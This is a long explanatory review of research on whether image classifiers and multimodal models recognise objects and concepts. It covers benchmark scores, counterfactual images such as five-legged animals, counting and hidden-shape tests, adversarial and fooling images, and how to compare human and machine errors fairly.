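At medium effort, the same model scored 60 percentage points higher with different software. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 in July. OpenAI has an interest in showing its models at their best, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the claim. A low score in the standard set-up may therefore mean that the model lost track of what it had worked out, not that it couldn't work it out. The 99.9% result likewise reflects both the model and the software.

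Targeted training can also raise a score. The best program in the 2024 ARC contest scored about 54% using a method that included further training on the test tasks' own demonstrations. Mondorf and colleagues trained a tiny network called VARC from scratch on the three demonstrations for each of their tasks, and it solved 17.6% of the test grids. With 24 demonstrations per task, it solved 77.4%, well above Qwen, which is about 1,500 times larger. But VARC had learned those 1,600 rules from many examples, and ARC is meant to test whether a solver can learn a new rule from very few.

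Companies rarely disclose whether their models have trained on ARC-like tasks, but outsiders can look for signs. Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits in the grids with symbols such as "!" and "&", which doesn't change the logic of any task. GPT-5.2's average score fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2, so part of the original score depended on a detail that should have been irrelevant. They concluded that the model had adapted too closely to the usual number format, though some of the drop may have occurred because training data contains far more tables of numbers than tables of punctuation.

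Cost also matters, because a solver with a bigger budget can try more possibilities. According to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, contest programs may spend $50 on computing for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents per task. Astra scored 62.7% on a different test, at a cost of $26,098.

### Can these tests be run on a labelling service?

Nobody appears to have run any of these tests on an image-labelling service, such as Google's Cloud Vision or Amazon's Rekognition. The commercial products in the ARC studies were language models and multimodal models. A labelling service couldn't take most of these tests. It accepts one image at a time, so it can't learn a rule from demonstrations, and it can't draw a grid or explain an answer.

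GPT-4's score of 17% on "same and different" and o3's 5.6% on pictures of grids therefore don't help predict how often a service will mislabel a sheep. They are more relevant to the multimodal models that Microsoft now recommends in place of its older service, but even there, grids of coloured squares are very different from customers' photographs.

The design of HappyFaces would carry over better than its scores. A tester could photograph sheep on grass, sheep indoors, empty fields and empty rooms, 100 of each, and count how often the service returns "sheep". Suppose the counts are 95, 60, 40 and 2. Adding a sheep raises the count by 55 on grass and by 58 indoors, while adding grass raises it by 35 when there is a sheep and by 38 when there isn't. This service would be responding more to the animal than to the grass, but it would still return "sheep" for 40 of the 100 empty fields. At the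 price Chen and colleagues recorded for Google's service, testing all 400 photographs would cost about 60 cents.

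## Do multimodal models report what an image shows or what is usual?

Multimodal models describe ordinary photographs far better than captioning programs did a decade ago, and on some tests they come close to the best human descriptions. But ordinary photographs do little to show whether a model's answer depends on the picture, because the usual answer is nearly always right. A model that always outputs "four" when asked how many legs a dog has will rarely be wrong. Researchers therefore also use counterfactual images, which show familiar things altered so that the usual answer is wrong, and pictures for which no usual answer exists.

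### Nine models and 200 pictures

*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) compares four older captioning systems and five multimodal models, including GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. The nine models date from 2017 to 2025. Half of the 200 test pictures are a random sample from COCO. The other half are film frames, such as one of a nurse giving a boy an injection, which research assistants chose because understanding them takes some reasoning about people's behaviour.

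Twenty online workers described each picture, and 50 others voted for the best description, which became the reference. The four descriptions ranked just below it served as examples of good human descriptions, and the four ranked last served as examples of poor ones. Each multimodal model had to guess in one sentence what was happening in the picture.

To compare two sentences, the researchers used a language model that turns a sentence into a list of 3,072 numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. If a and b are the two lists, the similarity is

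a·b / (|a| |b|)

which equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction. By this measure the older systems were about as good as the poor human descriptions on COCO and clearly worse on the film frames. The multimodal models came close to the good human descriptions on both.

Film frames circulate online, so the newer models may have trained on some of them. Murlidaran and Eckstein therefore repeated the comparison on 100 pictures of their own that weren't online when the companies released the models. The multimodal models again came close to people, while OFA, the only older system tested this time, was well behind. Few tests of commercial models guard against familiar images this directly.

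### Five kinds of error

A similarity score doesn't reveal what went wrong, so the researchers also sorted the errors into five types.

| Error | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Misses a relevant object | A 2017 system missed a flashlight |
| Recognition | Finds an object but misnames it | Gemini took a wall lamp for a second gun |
| Scene understanding | Recognises a relevant object but leaves it out | Gemini recognised a hospital ward but didn't mention it |
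| Hallucination | Mentions something that isn't there | The 2017 system added a frisbee |
| Spatial dependence | Relies on different parts of the picture than people do | Covering one region changes people's descriptions but not the model's |

An object counted as relevant if the reference description mentioned it. For the older systems, the researchers could check which objects the detection software had found. This information isn't available for commercial models, so the researchers asked them follow-up questions, such as whether the person next to a wall had something in their hands. A model that had overlooked the flashlight in the person's hands might notice it when prompted by such a question, and the researchers would then record an error of scene understanding instead of detection. The newer models' low rate of detection errors may be partly due to this method.

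To test for spatial dependence, Murlidaran and Eckstein covered about a third of each picture with a black patch, in three positions in turn, making 600 masked pictures. People and models then described what was left. If covering a region changed the description a lot, that region mattered. Murlidaran and Eckstein correlated the effects of the three patches on a model with their effects on people, and recorded an error when this correlation fell two standard deviations below the average correlation between people.

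The multimodal models made few errors of the first four types, but spatial dependence errors persisted. These were also the mildest. Descriptions with them had an average similarity of 0.56 to the reference, compared with 0.71 for descriptions with no errors and about 0.4 for those with detection, recognition or hallucination errors. A model that describes a fire correctly from the smoke while people look at the flames hasn't necessarily made a mistake, and a correlation over only three positions can vary a lot by chance.

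### The surfer who falls off

One of the paper's examples shows a weakness in scoring descriptions by similarity. According to the human description, a large wave throws a man backwards off his surfboard. The 2017 system produced "A man riding a wave on a surfboard in the ocean", and an OpenAI model from 2024 described the surfer as "maneuvering his board on a breaking wave". Murlidaran and Eckstein present this as a simple scene that the models describe much as people do. If the human description is right, both models' descriptions leave out the fall and give what surfers usually do. All three descriptions mention a surfer, a board and a wave, so the models' descriptions would probably still get a high similarity score.

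The researchers checked the scores against human ratings, and the scores agreed with individual raters better than the raters agreed with one another. But they checked only descriptions from three of the older systems. The results support using the score to tell poor descriptions from better ones, but are weaker evidence for using it to measure small differences between good ones. The language models that calculated the similarities came from Google and OpenAI, whose image models were among those tested, so a shared style of wording could have raised those models' scores. Murlidaran and Eckstein warn against concluding that the models match people on all perceptual tasks, and cite earlier work on weaknesses in counting, orientation and spatial relations.

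### A dog with five legs

To make the usual answer wrong, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered familiar things. For the animals, they had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generate side views of well-known species and then add one leg to each. People rejected the unclear results, which left 68 mammals with five legs and 23 birds with three. (The image generator had habits of its own. When the team requested an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often drew the usual four.)

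In one example, the model receives a picture of a dog with five legs and the question "How many legs does this animal have?", with an instruction to answer with a number. The correct answer is 5, but dogs usually have 4. The second version of the prompt includes an instruction to count the legs, and the third replaces the question with one about whether this is an animal with four legs.

A wrong answer would mean little if the model couldn't recognise dogs or count to four, so Vo and colleagues also showed the models unaltered pictures of the same kinds of subject. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet all answered every question about these pictures correctly. This shows that the models knew the subjects, but not that they could count legs, because a model that never counts would also say "four" for an ordinary dog. A better control would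 show the legs without the dog, for instance as five posts of the same size in the same positions. The table gives the answers to expect from three imaginary models.

| Model | Ordinary dog | Five-legged dog | Five posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts correctly | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Can count but answers from habit | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Knows dogs but can't count | 4 | 4 | Varies |

The ordinary dog doesn't distinguish any of the three, and the altered dog doesn't distinguish the last two.

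The full set has 464 different pictures, each at three sizes, for a total of 1,392 images. They include logos with an extra stripe or point, flags with a star or stripe too many or too few, chessboards with a piece missing or replaced, and boards with one row or column more or less than usual. The optical illusions come in their original form and in a version that reverses the right answer. The grids are new patterns in which one cell breaks the rule. The table gives the five models' average results in percent.

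| Subject | Different pictures | Correct | Usual answer, wrong here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 91 | 2.1 | 94.1 |
| Logos | 69 | 6.1 | 93.0 |
| Flags | 40 | 9.3 | 88.9 |
| Chess pieces | 48 | 26.3 | 67.9 |
| Game boards | 28 | 2.3 | 93.5 |
| Illusions | 132 | 50.9 | 49.1 |
| Patterned grids | 56 | 22.4 | 43.5 |
| Average | | 17.1 | 75.7 |

The 17.1% figure overstates how well the models count. Questions about illusions have yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would get half of them right, and the average over the other six subjects is only 11.4%. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%. Even the bottom of that range is far above the models' average, though the wide spread suggests that some of the questions, or the time limits, were hard.

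The models also did poorly on the yes-or-no question, answering correctly for 25% of altered pictures, well below chance. But the question is ambiguous, since someone might fairly say that a puma is an animal with four legs even when the one pictured has five, or that a four-striped logo is still meant to be Adidas. Counting questions are less ambiguous. When Vo and colleagues told the models to rely only on the image, which should have removed most of the ambiguity, accuracy hardly rose.

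Outside such tests, answering with what is usual is a reasonable strategy, just as grass is often a useful clue that an image contains sheep. An apparent fifth leg in an ordinary photograph is far more likely to belong to another dog standing behind, so "four" is usually the better answer. The strategy fails when the image clearly shows a dog with five legs and the model still answers "four".

### Did the model miss the leg or ignore it?

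A model could answer "four" out of habit, or because it overlooked a thin leg or lost track while counting. The animal images can't distinguish these explanations, because a model that misses one of five legs also answers "four". A chessboard with one piece removed is more informative. It has 31 pieces, so a model that overlooks pieces should answer 30 or less, while a model that relies on habit should answer 32. In the paper's example of such a board, all five models answered 32. Across all the chess questions, the usual answer was nearly 12 times as common as all other wrong answers together.

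There is also evidence that the models' errors in counting animals' legs don't come from a failure to encode the image. A multimodal model has a vision encoder, which converts the image into numbers for the language model to work with. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of such encoders, and it got the leg-counting task right 95.3% of the time. The information about the extra leg was therefore mostly present in the encoders' output. However, the encoders presumably belonged to open models, since companies don't publish theirs, and the classifier may have picked up traces of the image editing as well as the leg itself.

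Another experiment suggests how much of the remaining error comes from giving the usual answer and how much from poor counting. The researchers removed the background, for example by cutting out the animal or changing a flag so that it no longer resembled the original. Correct answers rose from 17.1% to 38.1%, usual answers fell from 75.7% to 35.1%, and other wrong answers rose from 7.3% to 26.7%. When the models stopped giving the usual answer, they were right only about half the time. Removing the background therefore exposed many miscounts, though some may come from the editing, which can damage the part that the model has to count.

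Printing the subject's name, such as "Adidas", on the picture had the opposite effect and lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points. The logo hadn't changed, so this is good evidence that knowledge about the brand influenced the count.

Reasoning models gave the usual answer less often when they reasoned for longer, but their accuracy rose to around 40% and then fell. Longer reasoning may not have caused the fall, because models may reason longest about the pictures they find hardest. o3 answered 36% of the questions without any written reasoning. o4-mini could use software tools to crop and enlarge the pictures but did so on only 30% of questions, and access to the tools raised its accuracy by only two percentage points. Two open models trained specifically to count averaged 36% accuracy, about twice that of the five general-purpose ones.

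Vo and colleagues first published their results in May 2025 and later added GPT-5 and xAI's Grok-4, which behaved much like the models they had already tested. Grok-4 scored 17.7% and gave the usual answer 64.2% of the time. Both models date from 2025, so these figures don't describe the models on sale in late 2026.

### Counting triangles

There is no usual number of triangles on a white page, so models' mistakes in counting them can't come from knowledge about the subject. In *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated pictures containing one, two or three kinds of shape (triangles, squares or circles), with 1 to 20 of each kind, all outlined in black, equal in size and not overlapping. They asked eight models 200 questions for each number of kinds. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct counts for five of the models.

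| Model | One kind | Two kinds | Three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 60 | 56 | 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58 | 54 | 30 |
| GLM-4.5V | 56 | 49 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 39 | 23 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26 | 21 | 22 |

The paper says that models count reliably when there is only one kind of shape, but its best result for that level is only 60%. Guo and colleagues also found that the best models' counts at the easiest level were off by an average of about 4% of the true number. These models mostly miscounted by one or two, whereas in the tests on familiar things nearly all the wrong answers were the same number.

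The paper combines its results for all quantities from 1 to 20, so they don't show whether a model can count to five. A model that counted correctly up to eight and was always wrong above that could still score 40%. Subtracting one kind of error from the other would require the pictures and the altered animals to have matching quantities.

Guo and colleagues asked models to count the shapes in the left half of a picture, then the right half, and add the results. They also asked the models to count one kind of shape at a time. Either method might help a person, but most models did worse with the first and all did worse with the second. The researchers compared both results with scores for pictures that had only one kind of shape. The second method makes sense only for mixed pictures, which are harder anyway, so the size of the second drop is unreliable.

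When the shapes had random colours, GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V became more accurate, perhaps because neighbouring shapes were easier to tell apart, but Qwen and Baidu's Ernie became much less accurate. Colour doesn't change the number of triangles, so these shifts suggest that part of the difficulty is picking out the shapes rather than counting them.

### An aeroplane made of forest

Finding a shape can be hard even when there is only one. Hemmat, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested this with IllusionBench, a collection of generated scenes whose parts together form a second picture, such as a forest whose trees form the outline of an aeroplane. The software that generates the scenes takes a black-and-white shape and a description of a scene, and arranges the scene's light and dark parts to follow the shape.

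The collection has 32,505 images in three sets. One uses 48 shapes of 16 kinds of object, another uses 39 logos of 21 brands, and the third uses 456 emojis in six broad categories such as "animal". Each shape appears in 11 scenes. Sixty people labelled samples of the images with 95.6% to 97.2% accuracy, depending on the set.

The researchers first checked that a model could name the plain black-and-white shape, then gave it the scene and a list of possible answers. Most of the 14 models named the right shape in only 10 to 30% of images. Choosing at random among the six emoji categories would be right 17% of the time, so some models may have been guessing. GPT-4o did best on all three sets. Nearly all the models were better at naming the scene than the shape.

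This failure differs from the one with the five-legged dog. "Forest" is a true description, and nothing about forests makes "aeroplane" an unlikely answer when the question asks for a hidden shape. The check with plain shapes also rules out the possibility that the model lacks a label for the shape. The problem is most likely perceptual, since the model has to treat scattered trees as a single outline. Older classifiers showed a similar weakness in the cue-conflict tests, where they favoured an object's surface over its shape.

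Hemmat and colleagues caution against comparing the human and model scores directly. The people had read an explanation of the task with several solved examples, while the models were given only the question. The human scores show that the shapes are visible, but not how many people would notice the aeroplane without preparation. The models are from 2024 or earlier.

### How few lines make a car?

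Line drawings also remove colour and texture but keep the outline. In *Relative Drawing Identification Complexity is Invariant to Modality in Vision-Language Models* (2025), Freitas, Håvardstun and colleagues studied how far a drawing can shrink before a model stops recognising it. They took about 50 sketches of each of 20 things, such as a cat, a key and a house, from Quick, Draw!, a Google game in which people had 20 seconds to draw an object.

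A program then simplified each pen stroke. It drew a straight line between the two ends of the stroke and found the point on the stroke furthest from that line. If the distance was below a set limit, the line replaced the stroke. Otherwise the program kept the point and repeated the procedure on the parts of the stroke on either side of it. Raising the limit made the drawings cruder, and one drawing of a car went from 48 line segments to 17, then 12, then 7.

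For each thing c, the researchers looked for the drawing S with the fewest segments that a model still named correctly in at least a share ρ of N attempts. They call this number of segments the teaching size:

TS(c) = min |S|, such that the model answers c at least ρN times

Six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a version of Claude, received the drawings once as images and once as text listing the coordinates of the lines. The models generally needed fewer segments and were more accurate with images. Ranking the things drawn by how many segments they needed gave a similar order in both forms.

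These models could therefore recognise some objects with no texture and very little detail, much like the chair drawn in three lines. But teaching size measures the best case, so one simple sketch that the model recognises is enough for a low number, even if the model fails on every other sketch of the same thing. The researchers also kept only sketches that Google's network had recognised during the game, which favours drawings that are easy for machines to recognise.

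A model can also look better at recognising houses because it is biased towards more common objects, since a few lines could depict either a house or an envelope. Freitas and colleagues accounted for this with an estimate of how readily people think of each object, and the two orders of difficulty were still similar.

### Questions that chatbots got wrong

The newest of these tests is *Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, July 2026). In October 2025, each student in a graduate course on AI had to propose five questions that seemed easy for people but that leading chatbots got wrong. After removing duplicates, unclear questions and those that were too easy for models or too hard for people, the researchers had 235 questions, of which 43 combine a picture with a text question. They tested 38 models, though not every model could take every type of question.

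On the picture questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 66.9% over four attempts and GPT-5.5 averaged 58.7%. The standard errors are more than six points, so these scores don't establish which is better. Their predecessors, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, scored 36.0% and 37.8%.

Some of that improvement may come from how the students chose the questions. They based their choices on mistakes chatbots made in late 2025, so models from that period scored low partly by design, as ResNet-50 did on ImageNet-A. Models may still have improved, but probably by less than 30 points.

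Models also gave different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. Gemini 3 Flash was right on 64.5% of attempts but got 83.7% of the questions right at least once in four tries. So for about a fifth of the questions, a single wrong answer would have been misleading about what the model could do, although one right answer in four could also be a lucky guess.

Models still had difficulty counting things in a picture. On the 21 questions that involved this, no model scored above 57.1%, and many scored between 30 and 40%. The best score on six questions about recognising attributes and patterns was 41.7%. Both sets of questions are small, and Santelmo and colleagues did not test people, so "easy for humans" is the judgement of the students and researchers. The automatic grader that marked the answers agreed with human markers on 96.6% of a sample of text answers, so grading mistakes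 can't explain scores this low.

The counting score doesn't show why a model miscounts, because crowded pictures, hidden objects and familiar things with an unusual number of parts all lower it. To test for the last cause, a tester could show the model a chessboard with all 32 pieces, the same board with one pawn missing, and 31 plain counters in the same places. If the model answered 32, 32 and 31, the error on the second picture would come from the habit of associating a chessboard with 32 pieces. If it answered 32, 32 and 28, chess would not explain the error on the third picture.

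## Does failing to recognise an object show that a system lacks the concept?

If a program labels a sheep in a kitchen "cat", many people will conclude that it doesn't know what a sheep is. Their argument has three steps:

1. Anyone who has the concept of a sheep recognises sheep despite changes that have nothing to do with being a sheep.
2. The program fails to recognise a sheep when only the room has changed.
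3. Therefore the program lacks the concept of a sheep.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Testers can check the second premise, and sometimes it is false because the answer key lacked a synonym or the confidence threshold was too high. The first premise is harder to defend, because taken literally it would mean that people who fail to recognise an object also lack the concept. The students who took the LAION-C test presumably knew all 16 of its categories, yet they averaged 47% on its distorted pictures.

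A more reasonable premise is that a system with the concept usually recognises instances of it when nothing else interferes. A failure is then evidence against the concept but not proof, and its strength depends on how often a system with the concept would fail anyway. As an invented example, suppose such a system would miss the indoor sheep 30% of the time, because the animal is small or half hidden, and a system without the concept would miss it 90% of the time. A miss then triples the odds that the concept is absent, so even odds become 3 to 1. If the tester uses a sharp close-up and the 30% drops to 5% while the 90% stays the same, a miss multiplies the odds by 18. Much of the dispute is about how often a system with the concept would fail.

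### One bad label or a missing ability?

One wrong label is weak evidence that a system lacks a concept. A stronger argument looks at the other things people can do with a concept. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, observe that a person who has seen one or two examples of a new kind of object can recognise others, pick out their parts, imagine new versions and explain how they work. The neural networks of that time needed many more examples and mostly learned to name things. By this standard, a network could label every chair in ImageNet correctly and still not have much of a concept of a chair.

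Melanie Mitchell, one of the designers of ConceptARC, adds that a machine may succeed for reasons other than ability. In *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, an issue of her newsletter, she describes a system that classified skin cancers from photographs and used the presence of a ruler as an important cue, because photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one. If that system misjudged a cancer photographed without a ruler, the mistake would show that it had been relying on the ruler.

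Such rules diverge from the concept in new cases. In his interview with AXRP, Stuart Armstrong discusses how a hot-dog detector should treat an unfamiliar combination of sausage and bread. Some people who work on AI safety go further and argue that current AI systems lack strong generalisation, a general ability that humans use in all such cases. Someone with this ability notices that a situation is unusual, works out which features matter in it and only then applies a concept. According to an old story, Plato defined a human as a featherless biped, and Diogenes produced a plucked chicken. The bird fitted the definition, but the onlookers could see that the definition relied on the wrong features. By contrast, a classifier that uses snow to tell wolves from huskies keeps doing so until engineers retrain it.

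On this view, companies repair failures one at a time, with new data or extra software, and never supply the missing ability. But when a new model passes a test that the old one failed, either side can claim the result as evidence, of learning or of another patch. The view is testable only if it leads to a prediction, for example that a repaired model will do no better on kinds of change that the repair didn't cover. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 are evidence that the ability isn't completely missing, although outsiders can't check how closely its training resembled the games.

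### What infants and chimpanzees can show

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that failure doesn't necessarily show a lack of knowledge. He draws on Noam Chomsky's distinction in linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the past tense of "swim" but has made a slip, whereas one who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge to understand it.

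Psychologists who study infants have to distinguish a lack of knowledge from a failure to show it. Babies who drop their favourite toys may not know that unsupported things fall, or they may just have poor control of their hands. When researchers showed infants puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated, the infants stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. They knew that unsupported things fall, even though their handling of toys didn't show it.

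Testing under better conditions doesn't always reveal hidden knowledge. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers don't learn to speak, but their vocal tracts may be unsuited to English. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who lived with a human family. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Because he failed even without having to speak, Firestone considers it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

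People and image classifiers also have different limits. Human vision is sharp and colourful at the centre of the visual field but blurry and nearly colour-blind at the edges, whereas a network may receive a picture that is equally sharp throughout. Many networks must choose from a fixed list of labels, while people can usually answer in their own words. Firestone proposes making comparisons fairer by giving the machine human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or adapting the task to suit each.

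When Hosseini and colleagues filtered noisy photographs in 2017, Google's service recognised the gazelle it had previously missed. The filter removed an obstacle, roughly as the puppet shows did for infants.

A defender of a system can blame any failure on performance by suggesting one more obstacle that might have hidden its competence. The distinction between competence and performance is therefore useful only with some limit on what counts as removing an obstacle. A sensible limit is that the help mustn't teach the system anything about the concept. Filtering out specks, enlarging the picture or lowering the threshold meets this condition. Retraining a network on 3D models of school buses seen from below doesn't, because any later success may depend on newly acquired knowledge. Cropping a photograph to the banana is an intermediate case, since it teaches the network nothing about bananas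 but locates the banana for it.

A system with the competence must be able to use the relevant information for the task, so finding that information inside a model isn't enough to show competence either. Vo and colleagues found that the output of vision encoders mostly preserves the information that an animal has an extra leg. But the original image file also contains this information, even though it can't count legs.

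Comparisons can also be unfair because testers overestimate people. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring other minds against an inflated idea of human competence. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, he complains that researchers examine the machine's performance sceptically but pay little attention to how they choose and score the human equivalent. Borji's claim that people find the D2O categories very easy is an example, because his annotators only had to approve suggested labels. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) uses a case study to show how a human point of view can distort the interpretation of a machine's results.

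### An orange blob called "bagel"

Fooling images are patterns that look meaningless but that a network labels as familiar objects, often with high confidence. They seem to be strong evidence for the argument from failure, because a system that labels an orange-yellow blob as a bagel apparently lacks the concept of a bagel. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested how people label such images when they have to choose from the machine's own labels.

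In the first experiment, 200 people saw 48 images that had fooled AlexNet. Each image came with AlexNet's label and a random label from another image, and people had to guess which was AlexNet's. They chose correctly 74% of the time, where chance was 50%. Later versions used harder choices or other kinds of image. The table shows the percentage of people who matched the network more often than chance, and the percentage of images for which people's answers matched it more often than chance.

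| Task | People | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between the network's label and a random one | 98 | 94 |
| Choose between the network's first and second choices | 91 | 71 |
| Guess the network's label from a list of 48 | 88 | 79 |
| Answer "What is this?" from a list of 48 | 90 | 81 |
| Match a label to one of eight patterns like television static | 81 | 100 |
| Guess how a network misread an altered digit | 89 | 73 |

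The fourth task matters most for the argument because people labelled the pictures themselves instead of guessing what a machine would say. They worked under a restriction like the network's and often chose the same label. Zhou and Firestone point out that such networks have a limited set of labels. A network that must choose one of 1,000 labels for an orange blob may be choosing the least bad one, as the people did. If so, the answer "bagel" is poor evidence about its concept of a bagel.

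The 88% and 90% include everyone who matched the network more often than chance, so a person who matched it on 2 of 48 images counts the same as one who matched it on all 48. In the two tasks with 48 labels, average agreement was only about 10%, or roughly five images per person, compared with about 2% for guessing. Someone guessing at random would get two or more matches about a quarter of the time. The percentages therefore show that most people shared something with the network, but not that they usually agreed with it.

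Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed these results and ran new experiments. In one, they took ten of the images and replaced the random labels with alternatives that seemed to fit well. People then chose the network's label only a little more often than the 25% expected by chance. The researchers also selected fooling images that they judged to look least like the label, and people did badly on those. They concluded that humans and networks agree only weakly, and that how much they agree depends heavily on the experiment's design. An earlier conference version, *Humans Cannot Decipher Adversarial Images* (2019), had reported agreement ranging from well below chance to well above it.

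In his signed review of the 2020 paper, Firestone defended the original study. He and Zhou had set out to refute an earlier claim that the images were "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", and even the new analysis found agreement above chance in all their experiments. He compared the two measures to asking how many dieters lost weight and how much they lost on average. If 95% of dieters lose weight, the diet has some effect, though it may be small. He also objected that images hand-picked for being hard to decipher are weak evidence of what the method used to make them usually produces. But he accepted that one of the 2020 paper's new experiments found agreement no better than chance.

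The two sides disagree less about the data than their papers' titles suggest. People can often see some resemblance between a fooling image and its label, but it is usually slight. The network's inability to decline to give a label matters more to the argument from failure. This excuse is much weaker for a commercial service, which can return fewer labels or low scores. The service that returned "microwave oven" for a single white pixel in 2018 or 2019 could have returned only "white". A limited list of labels also doesn't excuse a program that misses a sheep when "sheep" is on the list.

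### The banana and the crocodile

A second kind of adversarial image starts with an ordinary photograph. Let f(i) be the network's label for image i, and suppose it equals the correct label l. An adversarial image adds a change δ such that

f(i + δ) ≠ l and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change and ε is a small limit. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, give the example of a photograph of bananas. By changing each pixel value by at most 1% of its range, they made ResNet-50 label it "baseball", "power drill" or "African crocodile", depending on the change they chose.

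This seems to fit the first premise perfectly, because a change of 1% doesn't affect whether something is a banana, and no dirt, darkness or odd angle hides the fruit. Wichmann and Geirhos conjecture that no change this small could make a person see the bananas as a crocodile, and they invite others to prove them wrong.

The comparison still isn't completely even, because it sets a worst case for the network against something closer to an ordinary case for people. An attacker can use the network's internal calculations to search for a harmful change, and nobody can search a human brain in the same way. Small changes can influence people under difficult conditions. In a study that Wichmann and Geirhos review, people saw pictures for about 70 milliseconds and chose between related classes such as dog and cat, and somewhat larger adversarial changes affected their answers. But these people were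 right only about 75% of the time to begin with, and mistaking a cat for a dog is a much smaller error than mistaking a banana for a crocodile.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave a more radical reply in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They altered training photographs slightly so that an existing network misclassified them, for example labelling a dog as a cat, and then replaced the correct labels with the network's wrong ones. To a person, the new collection looked mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on it classified unaltered photographs far better than chance. It could have learned this only from the faint patterns the researchers had added, so those patterns must also occur in real photographs of cats and help to predict the label.

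If this is right, the network that classifies the bananas as a crocodile has detected a feature that does occur with crocodiles in photographs and that people have overlooked. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020), Buckner considers whether such features are real patterns worth investigating or artefacts of the way networks process images. In medicine or physics, a useful pattern that no human can see might be a discovery.

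Ilyas and colleagues' result explains the error by showing that the network has found patterns that do help to predict labels. For everyday labels, though, it is still an error, and the result doesn't show that the network has the concept. Grass also helps to predict sheep, but it isn't part of a sheep. Likewise, a faint pattern that anyone can add to a photograph of bananas without producing a crocodile isn't part of a crocodile. The word "crocodile" refers to animals of a certain kind, so a rule that applies it to fruit has missed what the word means, however well the rule works on ordinary photographs.

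### Can success show that the concept is there?

Inferring from success that a system has the concept has the same weakness as inferring from failure that it lacks it. In the invented example, suppose a system with the concept correctly labels 95% of sheep on grass, and a system that relies on the grass correctly labels 90%. A correct label then multiplies the odds that the system has the concept by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which is almost no evidence. Success is stronger evidence on a test where the usual shortcuts fail.

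In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) apply this reasoning to claims that neural networks are good models of human vision. They argue that a network can predict people's behaviour or brain activity well while relying on quite different features from those people use, because many features occur together in natural photographs. They prefer experiments that vary one feature at a time, such as those with cue-conflict images.

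Wichmann and Geirhos understand both the excitement and the disappointment about neural networks. They think clearer goals would resolve part of the conflict, since a model can be excellent at predicting and poor at explaining. They call the networks of 2023 "promising—but not yet adequate" as models of how people recognise objects. They also criticise sceptics who conclude from one network's failure that no neural network could do a task. One success proves that the task is possible, but a failure shows only that this network, with this training, didn't learn it. Funke and colleagues similarly found that feedback connections, which earlier researchers had thought necessary for some visual reasoning tasks, might not be.

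A tester can learn more from the same answers by comparing which pictures two observers get wrong. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) measure this overlap with error consistency, κ, which is 0 when two observers agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they succeed and fail on exactly the same pictures. The LAION-C team later used the same measure.

Suppose a service labels 80 of 100 pictures correctly and a person labels 90 correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right or both wrong on about 74 pictures (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74). If both are in fact right or both wrong on 80 pictures, κ is (0.80 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74), or about 0.23.

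Most of the 80% agreement comes from both observers usually being right. With these figures, both are right on 75 pictures and both are wrong on 5, whereas unrelated mistakes would give 72 and 2 on average. Observers with unrelated mistakes would still share five or more of them in about one in 40 such tests, so 100 pictures is a rather small sample.

On the 1,280 cue-conflict images, which combine one object's shape with another's surface, the average κ was 0.331 between two people, 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, and 0.080 between people and AlexNet. CORnet-S was modelled on the brain, and its designers described it as the best current model of the part of the primate brain that recognises objects. Its κ was 0.066 with people but 0.711 with ResNet-50. Different networks made much the same mistakes, and Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and networks very probably use different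 strategies.

Some of these low values may come from a limit on κ itself, because two observers with different accuracies can't make all the same mistakes. In the example with accuracies of 80% and 90%, κ can't exceed 0.62. If people were right on 80% of pictures and a network on 20%, it couldn't exceed 0.12. Networks that follow texture would have low accuracy on cue-conflict images if only the shape counted as correct, so a κ of 0.07 there may be weaker evidence against them than it seems. But the limit can't be the whole explanation, because on ordinary ImageNet photographs, in a comparison that used only two people, people and networks had similarly high accuracy and the more accurate networks were less consistent with people.

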